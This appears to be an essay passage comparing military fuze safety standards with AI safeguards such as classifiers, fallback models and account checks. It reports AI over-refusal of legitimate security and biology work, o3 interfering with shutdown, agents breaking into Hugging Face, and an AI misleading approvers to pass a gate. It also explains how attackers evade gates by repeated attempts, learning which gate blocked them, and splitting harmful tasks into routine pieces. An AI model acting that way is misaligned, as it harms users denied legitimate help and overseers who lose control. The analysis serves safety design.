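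A dud is a munition, or a part of one, that failed to function when it was meant to. Fowler's best example is a fuze that received all the correct signals for arming and firing but did not set off the warhead, perhaps because of a broken circuit or a defective explosive. He distinguishes this from a fuze that sensed the wrong conditions after launch and stayed safe. In that case only the munition is a dud, because the fuze worked as designed.

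The two cases need different solutions. Better manufacturing reduces the number of defective fuzes, but if a sound fuze's arming conditions do not match the way people use the weapon, the designers have to change the conditions or the users have to change their tactics.

### What remains after a failure

A munition that fails to explode still contains its explosive, and it may lie where soldiers or civilians will find it. An electronic fuze may also hold enough charge to fire. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires such a fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes after it fails or reaches the end of the period for which it can be armed. The means of draining the charge must not be open to shared failures, because the fault that stopped the fuze from firing might then also keep it charged.

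The draft of Revision F that Janow presented replaced the 30-minute limit with a time "as short as practical" for the weapon's use. The new limit could be stricter for a missile that flies for a few seconds and looser for a weapon that has to wait for its target.

Some munitions also have a sterilisation feature, which makes them permanently unable to function. Sterilisation does not remove the explosive, so Revision E requires features that help disposal teams make the fuze safe, even if the fuze can sterilise or destroy itself. Fail-safe design therefore protects the people who launch a munition but leaves some of the danger for anyone who finds it later.

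### Unexploded bombs in the Falklands

Britain and Argentina fought a ten-week war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentine aircraft bombed the British fleet from very low altitude, and at least 13 bombs struck eight ships without exploding on impact. The total is uncertain, partly because HMS Ardent may have had more than one unexploded bomb aboard when she sank. If all these bombs had exploded, the extra losses might have endangered the British operation.

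The common explanation is that pilots released the bombs too low for the fuzes to arm. A bomb released in level flight from 30 metres falls for about two and a half seconds, so a fuze with a three-second arming delay would still be unarmed when it hit. On this explanation the fuzes worked as designed, since the delay is there to protect the aircraft.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. On 27 May, two aircraft dropped six bombs on the British base at Ajax Bay. Only one exploded, killing five people, and two of the others came to rest inside a building. According to the RAF Bomb Disposal Association's *RAF Bomb Disposal Unit Deployment to the Falkland Islands*, the low release was an assumption and the type of fuze was unknown. A defective or wrongly set fuze would also have left a bomb unexploded.

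Even the bombs that failed did serious harm. One passed through the hull of HMS Glasgow, which soon had to return to Britain. HMS Antelope arrived in the anchorage on 23 May with two unexploded bombs on board, and one exploded while army engineers were trying to make it safe, killing one of them. *The Forgotten Few of the Falklands*, an account of the disposal teams, identifies him as Staff Sergeant James Prescott. The ship caught fire and sank the next day.

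Argentine crews had an obvious reason to shorten the delay or fly higher once they knew about the failures. They could have learned of them from the BBC, which announced on 23 May that ships were carrying unexploded bombs, according to *Falklands Part 16*, part of Naval Gazing's blog history of the war. The results afterwards were mixed. Three bombs sank HMS Coventry on 25 May. On 8 June, four failed to explode in HMS Plymouth, while others dropped the same day destroyed the landing ship Sir Galahad. If the crews did change their fuzes or tactics, the change solved only part of the problem at best. The Falklands case is therefore good evidence that crews had a motive to loosen a gate, but it does little to show that they acted on it.

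### Refusal, fallback and suspension

When an AI gate closes, the user may get a refusal, an answer from a weaker model, or no access at all. Anthropic has used a weaker model since it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic considers this far better for the user than a refusal, and its early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also released the model behind Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group that included network defenders.

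A fuze has no equivalent of this arrangement, because it cannot set off a weaker explosion instead. Fallback makes failing closed much less of a burden on honest users, who lose only the difference in capability between the two models. An attacker also loses only that difference, so the method depends on the weaker model being unable to do the dangerous task.

In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. The company describes the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work inside a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer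 harmful ones get through. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging than the old one.

The US government responded much more drastically to the Amazon report, imposing export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A fuze that cannot sense a launch likewise stays safe, even if a launch is taking place. The defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost it too. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

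### Blocked biology users

Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. The company thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it accepted that people asking about their lab results would get a weaker model.

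Two months later Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content with advice from internal and outside experts, then retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent, with doctors and students gaining the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The average rate of fallbacks can therefore be low even when one profession is blocked entirely.

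Outside measurements help show whether such changes let dangerous requests through. BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, has 542 questions that specialists wrote and sorted by risk. Its two scores are the share of hazardous questions that a model refuses and the share of harmless or nearly harmless ones that it answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models after their release.

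| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless and near-boundary questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October to 5 November 2026 | About 99 percent throughout | From 37.3 to 56.7 percent |
| Grok 4.7, early October to early November 2026 | From 88.5 to about 80 percent | Slight rise, within 97 to 99 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in earlier repeat tests | From 46 to 74 percent | Roughly steady |

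Anthropic's change to Opus 5.5 reduced safety very little on this test, which suggests that the old classifier had been blocking many questions needlessly. The change to xAI's Grok 4.7 looks like an ordinary trade of safety for usefulness, and a poor one, since the model already answered nearly every harmless question. Pressure from users can thus lead a company to build a better gate or merely a looser one. We can't tell from a fixed set of questions how either gate would hold up against someone who rephrases a refused request. Opus 5.5 also still failed to answer more than 40 percent of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

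### Blocked defenders

Security staff face a harder version of the problem because they use the same words as attackers to describe attacks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help strengthening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

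These figures need some caution because the three models in the study date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. The models also differed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing 19.5 percent of requests and Llama 3.3 only 6.6 percent.

Most surprisingly, models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team, but only 11.6 percent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. When the researchers removed the statements from refused requests, the refusal rate for those tasks fell to 13.7 percent, though part of that fall may come from asking again. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 percent for requests that combined a claim of permission with words such as "exploit", seems to be based on only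 about ten requests, judging from the other percentages.

By the standards of fuze design, the models were right not to accept a typed claim as an arming condition, but they were wrong to count it against the user. In Fowler's terms, many of these refusals resemble a bomb dropped too low to arm more than a dud. The students had permission, but the models could not detect it. An account whose owner the company had already checked could have supplied that evidence.

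Hugging Face met the same problem in a real attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff turned to leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents had no classifiers restricting them. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, ran it on the company's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

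It is unclear whether the agents were still active when the providers blocked Hugging Face, so the refusals may have delayed the investigation without giving the agents more time. The company advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving one's own systems. It did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, repeats the advice to test such a model in advance. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for the security firm Cisco Talos, also argues that restrictive models hamper the response to live attacks, though the firm sells security services and has an interest in that view.

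If many defenders follow this advice, commercial gates will inconvenience them less, but more people will have capable models with no gate. A company that blocks too much honest work may therefore weaken the protection it meant to provide, even if its gate stops every attacker.

### When failing closed is dangerous

Whether a block is worth its cost depends on who sends the blocked requests. Let *q* be the share that are harmful, *H* the harm that blocking one of them prevents, and *C* the cost of blocking an honest one. Blocking does more good than harm if

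*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose that one blocked request in 10,000 is harmful and that blocking it prevents $10 million of damage. Blocking all 10,000 is worthwhile if each honest user loses less than about $1,000. A student with homework loses far less than that, but a hospital whose network is under attack could lose far more in an hour.

In biology, *H* might be a pandemic, and most research can wait a day for a weaker model or a human colleague. The sixth premise is reasonable there, at least while the block is temporary, but months without the best tools could delay treatments. In network security, *C* rises sharply during an attack. *H* may also be smaller than it looks, because it should include only the harm that the refusal prevents, and an attacker who is refused can often use an ungated model instead.

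Missiles can have the same problem. If a ship fires an interceptor at an incoming missile and the interceptor's fuze wrongly stays safe, the crew may die because of a feature meant to protect them. The services therefore require high reliability as well as safety, and test for both. AI companies publish more about how well their gates withstand attackers than about how often the gates wrongly block a verified defender in an emergency.

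A closed gate could harm automated defenders more than human ones. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent might fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job. Fallback could cause a similar problem if the agent's software ignored the notice that a weaker model had taken over. Anthropic explains on its support site that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attacker's commands in a log could close the gate on the agent examining them.

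A company can make this failure less dangerous by reporting every block and fallback in a form that software can recognise, so that the agent stops and calls a person. Defenders can also rehearse with realistic attack logs before they rely on a model, so that if the gate is going to close, they find out while they still have time to arrange another tool.

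## Accident, deliberate defeat and hazards that go round the gate

The seventh premise of the AI argument is that nobody is trying to fake the conditions. The rules of MIL-STD-1316 depend on this premise because they deal almost entirely with accidents.

### Threats that the standard assumes

Revision E defines a safety system failure as a failure to prevent "unintentional arming or functioning". If thieves stole a missile and launched it, the fuze would sense a genuine launch and arm, and by this definition its safety system would have worked.

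The hazards in the standard fit the definition. *MIL-STD-1316E* tells designers to consider credible environments, meaning those a fuze may meet between manufacture and disposal, such as extreme temperatures, humidity and electrical effects. They need to consider a combination of these only if they can reasonably expect it to occur. A credible failure mode must also have a reasonable probability of occurring.

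A fuze must also stay unarmed through lightning, static electricity, radio energy and power supply surges. The list in *MIL-STD-1316E* includes electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion can produce, so some of the hazards may come from an enemy. But the fuze has to withstand only the energy of the pulse, not an enemy who has studied how the fuze works.

*MIL-STD-1316E* has a similar rule for firmware, the permanent software inside a device. No credible environment that the fuze would otherwise survive may erase or alter its firmware. The rule does not mention someone deliberately rewriting the firmware.

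Soto, a fuze engineer at China Lake, lists the standard tests for a fuze. Engineers jolt it, tumble it, vibrate it and drop it from 5 feet and from 40 feet. After the 40-foot drop, the fuze only has to be safe enough to dispose of. Engineers also store it at temperatures from −65 to 160 degrees Fahrenheit and expose it to salt fog, rain and dust. None of these tests involves trying to trick the fuze into arming.

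The standard assumes the crew may make mistakes but want the fuze to be safe. *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* includes "accidental mishandling" among the things a fuze must survive. If a fuze has a visual indicator, *MIL-STD-1316E* calls for a green background with an S when the fuze is unarmed and a red or orange background with an A when it is armed. A broken indicator must never wrongly show that the fuze is unarmed. These precautions help an armourer check whether a fuze is armed, but would not stop one who wanted to cause an explosion.

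The main exception is the advisory guidance on cybersecurity in Revision F. Nuclear weapons, which the standard excludes, carry separate controls against unauthorised use.

A fuze standard can reasonably concentrate on accidents, because armed forces already use guards, locked magazines and military discipline to keep munitions away from people with bad intentions. A fuze that had to identify its crew would also have more parts that could fail in battle. But an AI company sells access to strangers, so copying only the fuze rules would leave out the protection that guards provide. Its gates also have to help keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them.

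### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a fall releases one lock on a fuze, no one is then trying to release the other, but a person who deliberately gets past one safeguard can study the next and try again.

Repetition alone makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

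With *p* at one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 percent |
| 3,000,000 | 95 percent |

A program that made one attempt per second would reach a million in less than 12 days.

Even 63 percent understates the company's risk, because the formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Suppose that only one of a million approaches works. An attacker who chose at random each time, sometimes repeating failures, would have a 63 percent chance of finding it in a million attempts. An attacker who never repeated a failure would be certain to find it within a million attempts, and would need about half a million on average.

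Attackers may also learn which gate stopped them. Suppose two independent gates each let through one attempt in a thousand. An attacker who has to get past both at once, and learns nothing from failing, needs a million attempts on average. If he can tell which gate stopped him, and can keep whatever worked on the first while he tries the second, he needs about 1,000 attempts for each. Independence still makes his task harder, but the attempts now add up to about 2,000 instead of multiplying to a million.

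A company can make this kind of learning harder by giving the same refusal whichever gate blocked the request. But honest users benefit from an explanation, and under Wybitul's proposal they would learn which verification they lacked. The company could explain missing credentials, since a user who learns that he needs a biosafety certificate still has to get one. It could withhold the classifiers' judgements, because knowing how close he came to passing may help a user work out what to try next.

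Attackers can also look for a weakness that all the gates share, which an accident would expose only by chance. Researchers have defeated layered AI safeguards in published experiments, so companies cannot assume that several layers will stop a determined attacker.

### Deterrence and detection

A gate can be useful even if it does not stop every attacker. Many people who might misuse a capability are curious, angry or careless, and will not spend weeks on it. A gate that requires several conditions makes misuse take more effort, which discourages most of these people.

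Some dangerous uses of AI are also accidents. An employee may give the wrong customer access, or a customer's software may call a dangerous tool by mistake. In these cases nobody is trying to fake the conditions, so the fuze argument applies with little change. A second condition that depends on different evidence will probably catch the mistake.

Against deliberate attackers, the main benefit of a closed gate may be that it creates evidence. A failed attempt leaves a record, and the company can close the account. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt leads to this. When both *p* and *d* are small, the chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is about

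*p* / (*p* + *d*)

If *p* is one in a million and *d* is one in a thousand, the result is about 0.1 percent. The account lasts about 1,000 attempts on average. The attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to regain a 63 percent chance of success.

The protection then depends on how hard it is to open an account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its models. If that figure is roughly right, a well-funded organisation could easily obtain 1,000 ordinary accounts. Obtaining 1,000 accounts would be much harder if each required a government ID check and a hardware key, as OpenAI requires in its access programme for individual defenders.

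Developers mostly claim that their safeguards reduce and detect misuse, not that they make it impossible. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it said it aimed to make jailbreaks harder, detect those that occurred, and improve its defences in response. The following month, OpenAI wrote that it might suspend the accounts of people who sought dangerous biology and, in the worst cases, notify the police.

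More independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort required had increased for some models. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

Seven hours of searching is a long time for someone acting on impulse, but a professional could finish within a working day. The comparison covers only two models, and the Institute found that the strength of safeguards varied widely between companies and subjects. An expert's search time also overstates the protection once somebody publishes the result, because others can then use it without searching.

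Research from the Institute in early 2026 supports the case for detection. The researchers found that automated attacks were hard to stop by examining one exchange at a time, but set off many alarms while the attacker was still searching. They recommended that developers also look for patterns across many requests. A gate that is weak against a single well-prepared attempt may therefore still expose the preparation, if someone examines the alarms.

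Detection also has to come before the harm. This is much easier with a biological weapon, which takes months of laboratory work, than with an attack on a computer network.

### A system that can satisfy its own conditions

Some AI systems can plan ways past a gate, unlike a missile's guidance computer, which may send a false launch signal because of a fault but does not plan to. If a gate blocks an AI system's task, the system may treat getting past it as the next step. It might use a password it has found, change a record, or mislead a person about the job when asking for approval.

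This case differs from that of a dishonest customer because the customer may be honest and unaware of what the system is doing. The system need not be hostile or want freedom. An instruction to finish the task may be enough if training has rewarded finishing more strongly than respecting the limits on how to do it.

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported a small example in 2025. It told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while working through a series of problems, and the model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. The experiment was artificial, and the model may have given too much weight to its instruction to complete the problems. But the shutdown was a control on the model that the model was able to change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed that similar behaviour could affect real companies.

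Deterrence does little here, because an AI system has no career to lose and banning the customer's account punishes the wrong party. Detection can work better than it does with people, because the company can record every action the system takes. The company may also be able to read the system's written reasoning, although that does not always fully explain why the system acted.

The gates should depend on something outside the system's reach. For example, a person could approve the job from a separate machine, using a hardware key the system cannot operate and relying on evidence it did not supply. When several systems work together, the company has to consider their permissions as a group, because a system that cannot open a gate may be able to send a request to another that can.

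Developers can test for this behaviour in an isolated environment by giving a system a task that it can complete only by passing a closed gate, and seeing whether it stops and reports the problem. A fuze needs no such test, because it cannot act on anything outside itself. Even if the AI system stops and reports the problem, this is limited evidence, because it might find opportunities in real work that the testers did not think to include.

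### The rocket on USS Forrestal

Harm may also arrive by another route while the gates work perfectly. On 29 July 1967, the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal was off Vietnam, preparing to launch an air strike. The Naval Safety Command's *TDNH USS Forrestal Fire 29JUL67* attributes the fire that followed to a power surge, which set off a rocket on an aircraft on the deck as the aircraft switched to internal power. According to Soto, two teams had each bypassed a safety, thinking that the other safety would still provide protection.

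*The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004), a naval officer's thesis, says the rocket tore open an aircraft's fuel tank on the other side of the deck, passed through the aircraft without exploding, and fell into the sea. It does not explain why the warhead failed to explode. Other accounts credit the warhead's safety mechanism, which is plausible because the rocket had travelled only about 30 metres, and a fuze with an arming delay should still have been unarmed. The fuze almost certainly predated the original MIL-STD-1316, which was only six weeks old at the time of the fire.

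Burning propellant ignited the spilled fuel, and about 90 seconds later the heat set off a bomb. *H-008-6*, an official Navy history of the fire (Cox, 2017), reports that at least nine bombs exploded on the flight deck. The fire and explosions killed 134 people and injured 161.

The rocket's fuze apparently kept the warhead from exploding after the accidental firing, but it could not protect against burning fuel. The barrier in a bomb's fuze would not have helped either, because it separates the detonator from the main charge, and the fire heated the bombs from outside. Cox notes that eight of the bombs that exploded were of an old and unstable type, while other bombs on the deck withstood the fire as designed. Protection against this heating had to come from the explosive and the casing, and from the crew's ability to fight the fire.

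### Released, stolen and retrained models

An AI company's classifiers, identity checks and monitoring run on its own machines, so they control only use of the model through its service. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters, often called its weights, can run the model without these gates.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the parameters online, where anyone could download them. Even if Meta had reviewed every application perfectly, it could not have controlled what people did with that copy.

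Only protections inside the parameters survive such a leak, and of these, filtering the training data resists fine-tuning much longer than refusal training does.

The same is true when a company publishes a model deliberately. Before OpenAI released two models for download in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the level it classified as "High" risk. The test was sensible because OpenAI assumed the model was already armed and measured how much harm it could do. But OpenAI used the training methods of 2025, and if better methods appear later, it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

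Theft would have the same effect, but the company would not choose when it happened. The security measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 were meant to make theft much harder for criminals and most other attackers. Anthropic did not claim that the measures would stop the most capable states from stealing a model they had specifically targeted. However strong the gates on Anthropic's public service are, they would not affect a state that had stolen the model.

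Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy. The company keeps its monitoring and classifiers, but the customer's training may weaken the model's refusals, even by accident. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires manufacturers to present every altered fuze design, and every new use of an existing design, to the service's bomb disposal authority for advice. An AI company could similarly repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, before the customer can use the model.

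### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A gate that examines each request separately can stop harmful work only if at least one of the requests looks harmful. Many large tasks consist of ordinary steps. Someone planning an attack on a company may need a summary of a manual, a small program and a translation, none of which would justify a refusal on its own.

More classifiers of the same kind do not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of openly harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. If a harmful task consists of 50 requests that look exactly like ordinary work, the classifier has only about a 5 percent chance of flagging any of them, the same as for 50 requests from an honest customer.

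In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The group had given the model tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and some outside security researchers complained that its report lacked technical detail. By Anthropic's account, monitoring exposed the operation only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

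People can also divide a task between models. In a 2024 study, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that did not. For one type of harmful program, the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither model exceeded 3 percent alone. Both models are now old, but the result does not depend on a fault in either one, so each company could test its own model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

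Judging a customer's work over weeks instead of request by request would reveal some harmful projects, but the company would have to keep and examine far more of what people ask. It would also produce false alarms. If monitoring wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a service's 10 million honest customers, staff would have 10,000 innocent people to investigate. A customer who used several companies would still show each of them only part of the work. The companies could exchange warnings, as banks do about fraud, but the more detail they shared, the less privacy their honest customers would have.

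Other protections apply when someone tries to use what a model has provided. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. The check works the same whether the customer used a gated model, a stolen one or none at all. Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that does not.
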